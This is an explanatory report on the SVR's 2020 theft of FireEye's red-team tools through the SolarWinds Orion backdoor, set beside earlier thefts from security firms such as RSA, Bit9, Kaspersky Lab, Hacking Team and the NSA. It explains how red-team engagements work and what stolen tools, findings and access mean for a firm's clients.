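# The 2020 theft of FireEye's red-team tools and security firms as espionage targets

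## What a red team does and what it keeps

In December 2020 FireEye, an American security company, announced that a state-sponsored attacker had broken into its network and stolen the tools its red team used to test clients' defences. The attacker was the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, which got in through a tampered update of SolarWinds Orion, a network-management program. A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it as a real adversary would, so that it can find and fix its weaknesses. Some large organisations employ their own. Others hire one from a security firm, a company that sells security products or services, including testing and incident response (investigating a break-in and getting the intruder out).

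The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a rulebook for testing banks and other financial institutions, distinguishes red teaming from ordinary penetration testing, which looks for technical flaws and misconfigurations, often in a single system. A red team targets the whole organisation, including its staff, procedures and machines, without warning the people who defend the network. This makes the result more realistic, but it also means that an outside company may finish the job knowing how to break into its client.

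### One engagement from start to finish

Clients seldom let anyone publish an account of how a red team got in. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which tests operators of critical infrastructure at their request, sometimes publishes one with the client's cooperation and without naming the client. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, 2024), an advisory released on 21 November, describes a test of about three months by the agency's own red team. The European framework complements the advisory by setting out the formal steps before and after the attack.

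An engagement begins with an agreement on what the red team may attack and what counts as success. Under the European rules, the client lists the functions whose failure would do it serious harm (ten at most, as a rule of thumb) and the systems that support each one. For every system, it sets at least one "flag", a concrete objective such as reading or altering particular data. Only a small group of insiders knows about the test. Preparation can take up to six months.

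The next step is reconnaissance. CISA's red team started with no knowledge of the client's technology and used public sources to learn about its network, security products and employees. It then wrote tailored phishing emails to 13 people. One of them ran two malicious files, but a technical control the red team had not known about stopped both.

The red team searched the client's internet-facing machines for a way in. One server was running an old, unpatched service with a publicly known flaw. It also had a web shell, a small program that lets whoever finds it run commands on the server. Somebody had apparently left the web shell there after earlier security testing. The red team used it to enter and immediately reported it to the insiders who knew about the test. They found that the client's security staff had already reported the flaw in the old service, but nobody had fixed it.

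The red team moved through the network mostly by using credentials, such as passwords, cryptographic keys and certificates, which prove a user's identity to a computer. Two-factor login, which asks for a second proof such as a code on a phone, makes a stolen password much less useful but doesn't protect every kind of credential. From the web server, the red team reached a shared file store that held the personal folders of hundreds of users. There it collected 61 private keys and a working username and password in plain text. Two of the accounts it captured had full control of hundreds of servers. Within about two weeks of entry, it had taken over a machine that manages logins for the client's Windows network. It later reached several of the client's sensitive business systems, but never found a path to the network that housed the industrial equipment.

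After CISA officially notified the client's defenders of the entry point, the defenders spent several weeks cutting off the red team's access, until it held only four machines. The red team and the informed insiders then agreed that the defenders would watch and report without blocking, so that the test could continue. The European framework has a similar device, the "leg-up". If the testers get stuck during the active phase, which lasts at least 12 weeks, the client can give them access to the next system and log that it did so. A red team can therefore end a test with access that the client gave it or chose not to block.

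After the attack, the red team has about four weeks to write its report, and the defenders have about six to write theirs. Under the ECB's (2025) guidance on the red team's report, both sides use the two documents to go through the attack together in a replay, and the client uses them to plan its repairs. The testers remove their backdoors, and the passwords and keys they captured must be deleted or changed. Firms often sell a narrower retest of the repaired flaws. The next full test normally comes about three years later, because of the cost.

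### Four things a testing firm accumulates

A firm that runs red-team exercises for many clients over many years builds up reusable tools, findings about each client, access to clients' systems, and knowledge of what defenders can detect. A thief could use any of these, but they differ in whom the theft would harm and how long they would stay useful.

Red-team tools are the scripts, malware-like programs and frameworks that a red team reuses from one job to the next. FireEye had built its set over more than 15 years (FireEye, 2020). The tools ranged from simple scripts that automate reconnaissance to frameworks comparable to Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, two widely available attack kits, and FireEye had already released many of them to the public. Such tools work against anyone with a weakness they can exploit, so their theft poses a modest risk to everyone, and the firm's clients are not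 in much more danger than others.

Stolen tools can also lose their value quickly if the firm acts. Security software can recognise a known tool using detection rules, which describe the traces the tool leaves in files, memory or network traffic. A firm that has lost its tools can write and publish such rules, as FireEye did on the day it disclosed the theft. Defenders who install the rules can spot or block the tools within days, although many organisations will take longer. Red teams replace their tools anyway. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive at the time, said the company constantly updated its red-team research to reflect the adversaries it met, Cybersecurity Dive reported in early 2021. The main exception would be a tool that exploits a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet patched, because the tool could keep working until a patch arrived.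 FireEye's stolen tools contained no zero-day exploits.

A red team's findings are its records of one client's weaknesses, the attack routes that worked, maps of the client's network and the credentials captured during the test. If a thief takes them, the harm falls on that client and can be severe, because the thief gets the results of months of work without any of the activity that might have been detected. Because of this risk, European regulators require everyone involved in a test to refer to the client by a code name.

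How long findings stay useful depends on how quickly the client makes repairs, and repairs are often slow. A captured password is worthless once somebody changes it, but other findings last longer. Under the European timetable, up to 18 weeks can pass between the end of testing and a finished repair plan, plus the time the supervising authority needs to assess the reports. Many repairs come later still, though a client can start earlier on a critical flaw. Some weaknesses also exist for a reason. CISA's red team could read the shared file store because the client had switched on a risky setting to accommodate several legacy systems, and such a weakness may remain until the client replaces those systems. A stolen report could plausibly remain a good guide to a network for a year or more, with its network map staying useful longer than its list of flaws.

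Standing access gives a thief a more direct way in. It consists of accounts, keys or connections into a client's systems that stay open between tasks. A firm that only runs tests should have none once a test is over, but a firm that also monitors a client's network or responds to emergencies there may keep a connection open all year. Someone who steals that connection doesn't need to find a weakness, and the client's defenders may see nothing odd in activity from a supplier they trust. Revoking the access can make it worthless within minutes, but someone first has to know that it exists and suspect that it has been stolen. In the CISA case, the client's defenders did not know the web shell was there, and anyone who came across it could use it for as long as it stayed on the server.

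Knowledge of what defenders can detect is the hardest of the four to establish, partly because much of it exists only in people's memories. CISA uses one of its longer assessments to measure how long an attacker could stay on a network before anyone noticed. The European framework has defenders record what they observed beside each of the red team's actions, which shows the steps they missed. According to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, CISA's red team gained full control of both networks in two simultaneous tests, but the defenders at one organisation isolated affected machines within minutes while those at the other never noticed anything. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, adds that the more alert organisation caught the initial intrusion, and the testers had to continue from a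 simulated foothold. A spy with the records of both tests would know which network to enter first and which methods to avoid in the other.

The theft of this knowledge harms the client it describes. If the knowledge concerns a detection product that the firm sells, the theft harms everyone who relies on that product. The knowledge probably loses value slowly, over months or years, as organisations change their monitoring. Publishing detection rules does little to reduce the harm, because the thief has learned where defenders are not looking, and a rule for one tool detects only that tool.

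### FireEye and the SVR

FireEye had a large stock of all this in 2020 because testing was only one of its businesses. It sold software and equipment that screened email, network traffic and individual computers for attacks, and in late 2013 it had bought Mandiant, the incident-response company that Kevin Mandia founded in 2004. FireEye (2021) reported revenue of $941 million for 2020, with about $725 million from products, subscriptions and support and $216 million from professional services. It had more than 9,900 customers in 103 countries, including over half of the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021), Mandia told two committees of the US House of Representatives that his staff were responding to more than 150 active intrusions. He also described a catalogue of traces from thousands of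 past investigations, which the company used to work out who was behind a new intrusion. FireEye also sold governments intelligence about attackers through a paid subscription, as Mandia told senators in *Questions for Kevin Mandia, Chief Executive Officer, FireEye, Inc* (2021). The company split in 2021. Its products business became part of Trellix, and its consulting business carried on as Mandiant.

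The SVR is Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service and the successor to the KGB's First Chief Directorate. According to the UK government's April 2021 press release *Russia*, it mainly targets foreign governments, diplomats, think tanks, healthcare and energy. Security companies track its hacking group under several names, including APT29, Cozy Bear, Nobelium and Midnight Blizzard. The FBI, NSA, CNMF and NCSC-UK's *Update on SVR Cyber Operations and Vulnerability Exploitation* (2024), a joint US-British advisory, adds technology companies and defence contractors to the deliberate targets. The agencies say the SVR carries out these intrusions to collect intelligence and technical data, and to reach further victims through supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker first compromises a supplier whose software or access the real target trusts. A security firm can serve both purposes because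 it holds information about its clients and often has access to their systems.

### Why an AI developer would hire a red team

An AI developer that trains the most capable models has a particular reason to want this kind of test. Its most expensive work produces a set of files containing the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies these files can run the model without having paid to train it, so they are an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. The developer can ask its own staff whether such a service could steal the weights, but they built the defences and may overlook the same weaknesses they missed then. An outside red team can try to steal them. The flag would be the weights or a dummy file stored beside them, and the team's report would describe every route that came close.

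## Breaches of security firms and theft of hacking tools, 2011 to 2019

Intruders had stolen valuable material from security firms before the FireEye theft, with well-documented breaches at RSA, Bit9, Kaspersky Lab and Hacking Team between 2011 and 2015. In August 2016, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA is a government agency and built its tools for spying rather than for testing clients, but this section includes the case because it is the worst known outcome of tool theft.

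### RSA and the secrets behind SecurID

RSA was the security division of EMC, a large American data-storage company. Its best-known product was the SecurID token, a small fob that displays a six-digit code and typically changes it every 60 seconds. An employee logging in types the code as well as a password. The token generates the codes from a secret value called a seed, and the customer's server holds a copy of the seed to check them. Anyone else who has the seed can produce the right codes without the token.

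In March 2011 intruders stole RSA's seeds. The fullest account is WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*, which draws on interviews with RSA executives whose ten-year nondisclosure agreements had expired. The break-in began with an email to an employee in Australia. The attached spreadsheet exploited a zero-day in Adobe Flash, a program for playing animation and video, and installed a common piece of malware. An outside analyst later pointed out that the attack would have failed if the employee's computer had run a newer version of Windows or Microsoft Office. The intruders moved from that computer to others by collecting usernames and passwords, eventually including those of administrators.

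RSA kept the seeds on a single server in its manufacturing network. According to Todd Leetham, an analyst on the response team, one internet-connected server had permission to reach it through a firewall, although executives described the seed server as completely cut off from the internet. The connected server fetched some seeds every 15 minutes for delivery to customers. RSA also kept a copy of each seed after delivery, in case a customer lost theirs. The intruders used the permitted link to make thousands of requests a second, and over nine hours they copied what appeared to be the entire collection. Leetham traced the files to a hacked server at a hosting company, logged in and typed the command to delete them, but the intruders had removed them seconds earlier. WIRED attributes the theft to the Chinese military.

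RSA learned of the theft almost at once because an administrator noticed an odd login on 8 March and insisted that colleagues look into it. It was unusual for a company to discover its own breach. In his *Written Testimony* (2011) to a US House committee, RSA's executive chairman, Arthur Coviello, cited a study by the telecoms company Verizon in which 86 percent of victims had learned of their breach from somebody else.

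RSA announced the breach on 17 March, and nearly 90 employees spent weeks telephoning customers. But the company was vague about what the intruders had taken. In a public letter, it said it was confident that the stolen information did not allow a successful direct attack on SecurID customers, though it might weaken their protection as part of a broader one. This was true in a narrow sense, since a thief would still need a user's password or PIN and would have to know which seed belonged to whom. RSA had disconnected much of its own network partly to protect the records that matched seeds to customers. One critic quoted in Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* complained that RSA had told its customers too little for them to protect themselves.

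About two months after the RSA theft, attackers broke into the network of the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Lockheed called the theft "a direct contributing factor", according to The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* (2011). Officials told The New York Times that the attackers had combined some of the stolen data with other techniques to piece together the coded password of a contractor with access to Lockheed's systems. Lockheed then replaced 45,000 tokens.

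It is less clear how many other customers the thieves targeted. In October 2011 Coviello testified that RSA knew of only one attack in which the stolen information had reportedly played a part, and that the organisation concerned had called the attack unsuccessful. RSA's chief security officer, Eddie Schwartz, gave a somewhat different account, reported by SiliconANGLE (2011) the same month. He said defenders had detected and stopped attempts on Lockheed and two other defence contractors, Northrop and L-3 Communications. Both statements came from RSA, which had reason to prefer a low number. Both indicate that the attackers achieved little. RSA's quick disclosure may have helped, since the attempts came after it had warned its customers.

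RSA's owner, EMC, paid for much of the clean-up. EMC's *Form 10-Q*, a quarterly filing with the US financial regulator, puts RSA's cost of revenue at $128.2 million for the second quarter of 2011, up from $53.5 million a year earlier. Higher sales account for some of that increase, but RSA's revenue had grown by only 13 percent. In its results for the quarter, EMC (2011) expected a special charge for RSA to reduce its net income for the year by $56 million. That was roughly 2 percent of the more than $2.44 billion EMC expected to earn in 2011, but the same bill could have ruined a smaller company without a rich parent.

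### Bit9's forgotten certificate

Bit9 sold software meant to stop the sort of malware that had got into RSA. It let a computer run only programs from trusted vendors, a method called allow-listing, whereas ordinary antivirus software tries to recognise malicious programs and block them. The company had about 1,000 customers, including US government agencies and large defence, energy and financial companies, according to Firstpost's *Hackers breached security firm Bit9 then attacked its customers*.

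Allow-listing depends on knowing who made a program. Software makers prove this with a code-signing certificate, a cryptographic credential that lets them attach a digital signature to each file. A thief who has the certificate can sign malware so that it appears to come from the certificate's owner. This was particularly bad for Bit9's customers, because Bit9 was one of the vendors their computers had to trust.

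The intruders got in by attacking the database behind one of Bit9's public web servers. They could reach the signing certificate because of a mistake in July 2012. Bit9 told Krebs on Security (2013), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, that an employee had started a virtual machine (a simulated computer) containing the old certificate, which the company had not actively used since January. Bit9 had also failed to install its own product on a handful of its computers, which its chief executive, Patrick Morley, called "an operational oversight" in a statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2013).

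The thieves signed 33 files with the certificate. iTnews reported in *Bit9 hacked five months before detection* that Krebs searched for the files on VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files, and found one dated 13 July 2012. Bit9 learned of this on 29 January 2013, when an outsider who was not a customer alerted it. The thieves could therefore sign files as Bit9 for more than six months before the company found out. At least three customers received malware carrying Bit9's signature.

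Bit9 reported three victims among its roughly 1,000 customers. The thieves probably kept the number small deliberately, since each extra file they sent out would have raised the chance that somebody would examine it and ask why Bit9 had signed it. Bit9 may also have missed some victims, because it gave the figure before its investigation ended.

RSA and Bit9 both lost secrets that had already served their main purpose. RSA had a reason to keep its copies of delivered seeds, while Bit9 seems simply to have failed to remove its old certificate. A testing firm also has to decide whether to keep its reports and captured credentials when a job ends.

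### Duqu 2.0 at Kaspersky Lab

Intruders breached Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, with malware that the company named Duqu 2.0, after an espionage program that researchers had discovered in 2011. According to the company's announcement, *Duqu is back* (2015), their main goal was to spy on its technologies, ongoing research and internal processes. They were apparently not looking for a way to reach its customers.

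The attack probably began with a targeted email to an employee in one of the company's smaller Asia-Pacific offices, Security Affairs reported in *Duqu 2.0 the most sophisticated threat ever seen targeted also Kaspersky*. Investigators could not be certain, because the intruders had wiped that employee's inbox and browser history. The intruders used up to three zero-days, including one in the core of Windows that Microsoft patched on 9 June 2015, the day before Kaspersky Lab disclosed the attack. Attackers risk losing a zero-day when they use it, because the victim may find the flaw and report it to the software's maker. Using as many as three against one company suggests that the intruders valued its research highly.

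Kaspersky Lab found the intruders partly by luck. In early 2015 it was testing a prototype of a product for detecting advanced attacks, and the prototype picked up signs of one on the company's own network.

In Dark Reading's *Duqu 2.0 Attack On Kaspersky Lab Opens Chilling New Chapter*, the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, said he believed the intruders were studying how his staff found malware, how they processed it, and which kinds they examined by hand. An antivirus company receives far more suspicious files than its analysts can read, so software handles most of them. Someone who knew how the company sorted its files could write malware that would never reach a human analyst.

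Kaspersky Lab's *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* also links the same group to attacks at venues for the international talks on Iran's nuclear programme, and to a similar attack connected with the 70th anniversary of the liberation of Auschwitz-Birkenau. A group with such targets would want to know how close the researchers were to finding it.

Nobody has publicly identified a later victim of the Kaspersky theft, and there is no published figure for how much the intruders took. The company was confident that its clients and partners were safe. That may well be right about direct attacks, but it would be hard to confirm that the stolen knowledge did no harm. If somebody used it to get malware past Kaspersky Lab's products, the victims would see an attack that their antivirus had missed, with nothing to connect it to the 2015 breach.

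### Hacking Team's zero-days

Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold surveillance software to governments, police forces and intelligence agencies. Some researchers have described it as a penetration-testing company, but it bought zero-days and wrote its own spyware, so it was a security firm only in a loose sense. Its stock of working attacks makes it a useful comparison for a firm with a large set of red-team tools.

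De Tomas Colatin's *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)* dates the break-in to 22 May 2015. A hacker using the name Phineas Fisher claimed responsibility and said the aim was to punish the company for enabling human rights abuses. By Fisher's account, summarised in iTnews's *How a lone hacker cracked Hacking Team*, the break-in took one person about 100 hours, including two weeks spent writing a zero-day exploit for a device at the edge of the company's network. From there Fisher gained control of its main Windows network. Investigators never established whether Fisher was one person or a group, so the 100-hour figure may understate the effort.

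On 5 July Fisher took over the company's Twitter account and posted a link to more than 400 gigabytes of its data. The files included internal emails and about 80 percent of the source code for its spyware. They also showed that the company had sold to the governments of Ethiopia, Sudan, Russia and Saudi Arabia, among others.

The leak contained exploits for unpatched flaws, and other people began using them almost immediately. By 8 July, three exploit kits, which criminals use to infect computers through websites, had added an Adobe Flash zero-day from the leaked files, according to Threatpost's *Hacking Team Flash Zero Day Weaponized in Exploit Kits* (2015). The flaw affected every version of Flash, and Adobe released a patch the same day. A few days later, researchers found a second Flash zero-day in the leak, according to Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More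 Zero-Days*.

Spies used the leaked tools as quickly as criminals did. Also on 8 July, the research group Unit 42 found emails targeting the US government that led to the first of the leaked Flash exploits. Unit 42's *APT Group UPS Targets US Government with Hacking Team Flash Exploit* (2015) attributes them to an espionage group called APT3. The evidence is fairly strong, since part of the attack code was 99 percent similar to code from an earlier APT3 attack. The group seems to have fitted Hacking Team's exploit into a system it already had. Unit 42 could not obtain the final piece of malware, so it is not known whether the attack did any damage.

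In *The Italian Connection*, Moran and Koehl (2015) concluded that an unknown party had built at least two tools for generating attacks from the two Flash exploits. That party had shared the tools with several espionage groups, which Moran and Koehl believed to be in China. A leaked exploit can therefore reach people who would never have found or understood it in 400 gigabytes of files. FireEye's stolen tools, by contrast, included no zero-day exploits.

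### The Shadow Brokers and the NSA

The NSA's tools came from a hacking operation that security companies call the Equation Group. The Shadow Brokers first released samples and offered the rest to the highest bidder. They published more over the following months. On 14 April 2017 they released a large final set that included EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in Windows, and DoublePulsar, a backdoor that an attacker can install after breaking into a machine.

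How the NSA lost its hacking tools has not been established. In November 2017, Sophos' *Shadow Brokers cause ongoing headache for NSA* (2017) relayed a New York Times report that, after 15 months, NSA and FBI investigators still did not know whether a hacker had broken in, an employee had leaked the tools, or both. If it was a hack, Russia was the most likely culprit. Without knowing how the tools were lost, the NSA could not be sure that the losses had stopped.

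Unlike Hacking Team's Flash exploits, the Windows attacks in the April release were no longer zero-days. Microsoft had fixed the flaws in March, and announced this late on the night of the release (Roberts, 2017, *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks*). But many people had not installed the update, and within 11 days the security company mnemonic (2017) was citing reports of DoublePulsar on more than 200,000 machines.

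On 12 May, WannaCry began to spread. It was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands money to release them, and it used EternalBlue to pass between unpatched machines. It infected computers in at least 150 countries, according to Fortune (2017). NotPetya, which destroyed data, followed on 27 June. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, launched it by hijacking a Ukrainian accounting program, and WIRED puts the worldwide damage at $10 billion. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) attributes billions of dollars of damage to each attack.

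The leak was only partly responsible for the damage. The GRU had its own way into its first victims, and it might have built a destructive program without the NSA's tools. The leaked tools provided a reliable way to move between Windows machines, which the NSA had developed for its own use and which anyone could then use for free. Most of the victims had no connection to the NSA.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for "stockpiling" software flaws that they could not keep secret. The same criticism would apply to a private red team that found an unknown flaw and saved it for future tests without telling the software's maker.

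Computer owners had about two months to install the update before WannaCry and more than three before NotPetya, but many had not done so. A published fix protects only those who install it, and the same is true of detection rules for stolen red-team tools.

### The Chinese group that had the tools first

*Buckeye*, a May 2019 report by the American antivirus company Symantec, showed that the hacking group APT3 had been using some of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers released them. For two years, the public account had been that the tools first became available to others through that release. Symantec calls APT3 Buckeye, and Unit 42 had previously caught the group using Hacking Team's exploit. Security researchers generally regard APT3 as Chinese, and the US government charged three of its alleged members in November 2017.

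Symantec found that Buckeye had attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 with a version of DoublePulsar. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers released nothing until that August and did not release DoublePulsar until April 2017. Buckeye installed the DoublePulsar backdoor with its own tool, which Symantec calls Bemstour. The tool exploited two Windows flaws that were zero-days at the time. Microsoft patched one in March 2017 and the other in March 2019, after Symantec discovered it and reported it in September 2018.

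According to CBS News, Symantec identified the unknown Windows flaw and then searched its archives for earlier attacks that had used it, which led back to Buckeye in 2016. More than three years passed between the group's first known use of the tools and the public report. The reuse might still be unknown if Symantec had not kept the old samples or if Buckeye had chosen a different flaw.

Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely watched an NSA attack, captured the network traffic and built its own version of the tools from what it found, rather than stealing them. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar differed from the leaked one and supported newer versions of Windows. Buckeye also never used FuzzBunch, the program the NSA used to manage its tools, so it probably had only a few of them. Symantec found less technical evidence for two other explanations, a poorly protected NSA server and a rogue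 insider. The company had never before seen a group recover unknown tools used against it and then attack others with them, though experts had long discussed the possibility, according to Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*.

If Symantec is right, an organisation can lose control of a tool by using it where a capable opponent is watching. A red team runs this risk whenever it tests a network that a foreign intelligence service has already entered. The service could record the tools in use and learn which ones the client's defenders missed.

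Buckeye seemed to stop work in mid-2017, but somebody went on using Bemstour and Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar until at least September 2018, against targets that included organisations in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. Symantec could not tell whether Buckeye had carried on quietly or had passed the tools to someone else. The newest copy of Bemstour it found was dated 23 March 2019, 11 days after Microsoft had patched the second flaw. In *UPSynergy*, a follow-up study from the security company Check Point, Lechtik and Grossman (2019) noted that the group seemed to have developed abilities of its own and added a zero-day to the borrowed material. A skilled thief may alter a tool until its original owner would struggle to recognise it, so a company's report that it has seen no sign of anyone using its stolen tools offers only limited reassurance.

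### What the thieves gained

The five cases fall into three groups according to what the thief got out of them.

| What the thief gained | Case | First known use against others |
|---|---|---|
| A way into customers | RSA | About two months after the theft |
| A way into customers | Bit9 | Within two weeks of the mistake that exposed the certificate |
| Reusable weapons | Hacking Team | Three days after the leak |
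| Reusable weapons | NSA | Within 11 days of the April 2017 release, and a year before it in Buckeye's case |
| Knowledge of the defenders | Kaspersky Lab | None publicly known |

Thieves who stole the means to break into a security firm's customers attacked only a few of them, chosen carefully. The firm could do a lot to protect its customers by replacing tokens or revoking a certificate, but it first had to know about the theft. RSA found out within days and Bit9 after six months, which is probably why only RSA's customers were on their guard.

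Reusable attack tools did by far the most damage, mostly after someone had published them. Buckeye kept its tools private and used them against a handful of organisations over two and a half years. After the Shadow Brokers published theirs, hundreds of thousands of machines were infected within weeks. The damage may therefore depend as much on whether the thief publishes the tools as on their quality.

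What attackers learn about defenders is the hardest loss to quantify. Kaspersky Lab could only change how it worked, because no patch or cancellation could undo what the attackers had learned.

A testing firm could suffer all three kinds of loss, and it could also lose its findings about clients, which were not the main target in any of these cases. The RSA breach is the closest comparison, because RSA also held secrets that mattered mainly to its customers. The thieves appear to have wanted those secrets for use against a few defence contractors.

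## How the SVR entered FireEye and how it was found

The tampered Orion update that let the SVR into FireEye also went to thousands of other customers of SolarWinds, the Texas company that makes the program. Much of what the public knows about the intrusion comes from FireEye's own reports and from two hearings in the US Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2022) is the transcript of the first, held on 23 February 2021. Kevin Mandia testified there with Brad Smith of Microsoft and the chief executives of SolarWinds and CrowdStrike, a security firm that SolarWinds had hired to investigate. Mandia, Smith and SolarWinds' chief executive testified again three days later before two House committees. These witnesses knew the evidence first-hand, but they also had reputations to protect and so had reason to emphasize the attacker's skill, which would make the breach look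 more forgivable.

### The tampered update

Programmers write source code, which people can read and check, and an automated build process turns it into the finished files that customers install. Sudhakar Ramakrishna, SolarWinds' chief executive, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the intruders had planted a tool in the company's build system, which SolarWinds named SUNSPOT, and that this tool added the malicious code to Orion. The source code stayed clean, so a review of it would not have found the malicious code. Many software companies build their products in much the same way, and both Ramakrishna and Mandia warned that the method would work elsewhere. At the time of the testimony, SolarWinds did not know how the intruders had entered its network, though its investigators had narrowed the possibilities to about three.

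In October 2019 the intruders added harmless code to an Orion build to test whether it would reach the finished product. It did, and they spent the next four or five months designing the real backdoor, which FireEye later named SUNBURST. By March 2020 SolarWinds was unknowingly sending out the backdoor in official updates, and did so until June.

Every tampered update carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so customers had no easy way to tell that anything was wrong. The SVR did not have to steal a certificate, as the thieves at Bit9 had, because SolarWinds signed the updates itself. Standard security advice is to install updates promptly, so the most diligent customers were among those most likely to receive the backdoor.

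FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes SUNBURST's precautions in detail. It lay idle for 12 to 14 days after installation (Mandia told the senators 11), so a defender who noticed its first message would be less likely to connect the message with the update. It disguised its traffic as Orion's ordinary communications. It also looked for security software on the machine. If certain analysis tools were running, it did nothing and tried again later. It switched off some other security services. Once it was active, its operators could use it to copy files, run programs and restart the computer.

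Few of the customers who downloaded the backdoor suffered any further intrusion. Senator Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, said up to 18,000 had downloaded it, and Mandia put the figure at more than 17,000. SUNBURST's first message contained the name of the network it had landed on, which allowed the SVR to decide whom to pursue. Mandia told the U.S. House of Representatives that the attackers had then worked by hand inside about 100 organisations.

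Other counts vary, partly because nobody could see the whole campaign. Microsoft identified about 60 victims among its customers, but it could detect an intrusion only once the attackers reached its cloud services. The White House counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Senators cited a Wall Street Journal report that about 30 percent of the victims had no connection with SolarWinds. According to Mandia, the attackers' most common alternative was to try passwords leaked in other breaches. The range of 60 to 100 therefore fits the campaign as a whole, and the SVR may have exploited fewer organisations through Orion.

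Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the backdoor could not contact its operators. Ramakrishna confirmed that Orion did not need the internet for its regular work. Wyden then asked whether strict firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network, would have offered some protection. Mandia replied that it depended, and said that FireEye ran more than 600 red-team exercises a year and a firewall had never stopped one. That experience is a good reason not to rely on firewalls alone, but it doesn't really answer Wyden's question, because SUNBURST was of no use to the SVR if it could not contact its operators.

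### Inside a chosen victim

Once the SVR had picked a target, it generally followed three steps. It first stole whatever would let it log in as the victim's own staff, including passwords, cryptographic keys and tokens. A system issues a token after a successful login so that the user doesn't have to prove their identity again for every action. Someone who steals a valid token may therefore never be asked for a second proof of identity. In about 15 percent of the cases that Microsoft investigated, Smith said, the attackers forged the credentials that one system uses to confirm a user's identity to another. They could do this only after gaining a high level of control over the victim's network.

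With working logins, the attackers no longer needed much malware. They routinely removed their tools, including their backdoors, once they could connect through the same remote-access route as employees. They rented servers in the victim's country and gave them the names of real machines on the victim's network. FireEye reported that they also used one set of credentials to enter the network and different ones to move around inside it. The remaining sign of their presence was an employee's account logging in from outside, which was hardly suspicious during the pandemic, when so many people were working from home.

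The attackers obtained the particular credential for each account they wanted, although intruders who capture a senior administrator's account can often use it to open everything. Mandia compared their method to collecting the keys to individual hotel rooms one at a time when a master key was available. It took more work, but each login looked normal because the account ordinarily had access to the material. Mandia told the senators that wiping the victims' networks would have been easier than stealing from them so carefully.

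The second step was to read email and documents. The attackers concentrated on particular people and searched for keywords, as if someone had given them a list of what to collect. Smith told the US House of Representatives that they typically opened only a few email accounts per customer. They could open more at an important target. At the same hearing, Representative Eleanor Holmes Norton said they had compromised up to 3 percent of the email accounts at the US Department of Justice, or roughly 3,500.

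In the last step, the attackers took what each victim had that others did not: source code or software from technology companies, and red-team tools from FireEye.

The SVR had access to government departments, but 82 percent of the 60 victims that Microsoft identified were outside government. Smith suggested two reasons for targeting companies to the Senate Intelligence Committee. A contractor, consultant or computer-services company might hold a password to a government network while having weaker defences than the government itself. The SVR would also want to find out what technology companies that hunt for Russian hackers know about how those hackers operate. Both explanations are guesses about motive, but they fit FireEye, which had government customers and a catalogue of past intrusions.

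### How sparingly the intruders worked at FireEye

Senator Roy Blunt asked Mandia how long the intruders had been in FireEye's systems before anyone noticed. Mandia said "a couple months from initial access" and, a moment later, several months. If his estimates were right, the intruders probably began using their access in the late summer or early autumn of 2020, well after the first tampered updates. SUNBURST may have sat unused on FireEye's server until then.

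The intruders were active for only a small part of that time. Mandia described about three hours of activity on one day, then nothing for a week, then a couple of hours on another day. He thought this was partly because they were busy with at least 60 other organisations. Altogether, FireEye found several days of activity before it detected the intrusion. The intruders mainly targeted employees who worked with government customers, and they searched for files on government projects.

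Mandia thought the intruders cared more about staying hidden than about completing the mission. Such restraint limits how much an intruder can take, though that would matter less to one who already knew which files to take. It also gives defenders very little to notice, because many security products look for unusual volumes of activity, and a few hours of ordinary-looking logins a week would seldom stand out.

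### The second phone

FireEye found the intruders because its staff followed up a minor alert. In late November 2020, its systems flagged that a second phone had been registered to receive an employee's two-factor login codes. According to Mandia's written statement to the House, such alerts were common whenever a popular new phone came out. FireEye's staff checked anyway and found that someone other than the employee had registered the phone.

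RSA had discovered its breach in much the same way nine years earlier. Two-factor login did not keep the intruders out of FireEye, but it forced them to register a phone, which the staff could see. If the staff had assumed that their colleague had bought a new phone, the intruders could have carried on.

FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation, some working almost around the clock. Most of them had spent thousands of hours investigating other companies' breaches, and the company's own investigative software was already recording evidence on its network. The investigators soon suspected a foreign intelligence service, and they found that the intruders had reached the red-team tools. FireEye warned its government customers first, then announced the theft publicly on 8 December. Mandia told the senators that the company's lawyers had advised that it had no legal obligation to announce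 it.

FireEye still didn't know how the intruders had got in. The earliest trace of the intrusion kept leading back to a server running Orion, and after exhausting every other lead, the investigators took the software apart. The Orion update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable. FireEye converted these into more than a million lines of assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out. Few people can read assembly code well, but some FireEye employees could, and they found the backdoor.

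Mandia called this the last place anyone would look for an intrusion. Companies generally trust the software they buy, and few have the staff to check it in this way. A victim without FireEye's specialists might have found the second phone, removed the intruder's access and never learned how the intruder got in. The SVR could then have returned through the same backdoor.

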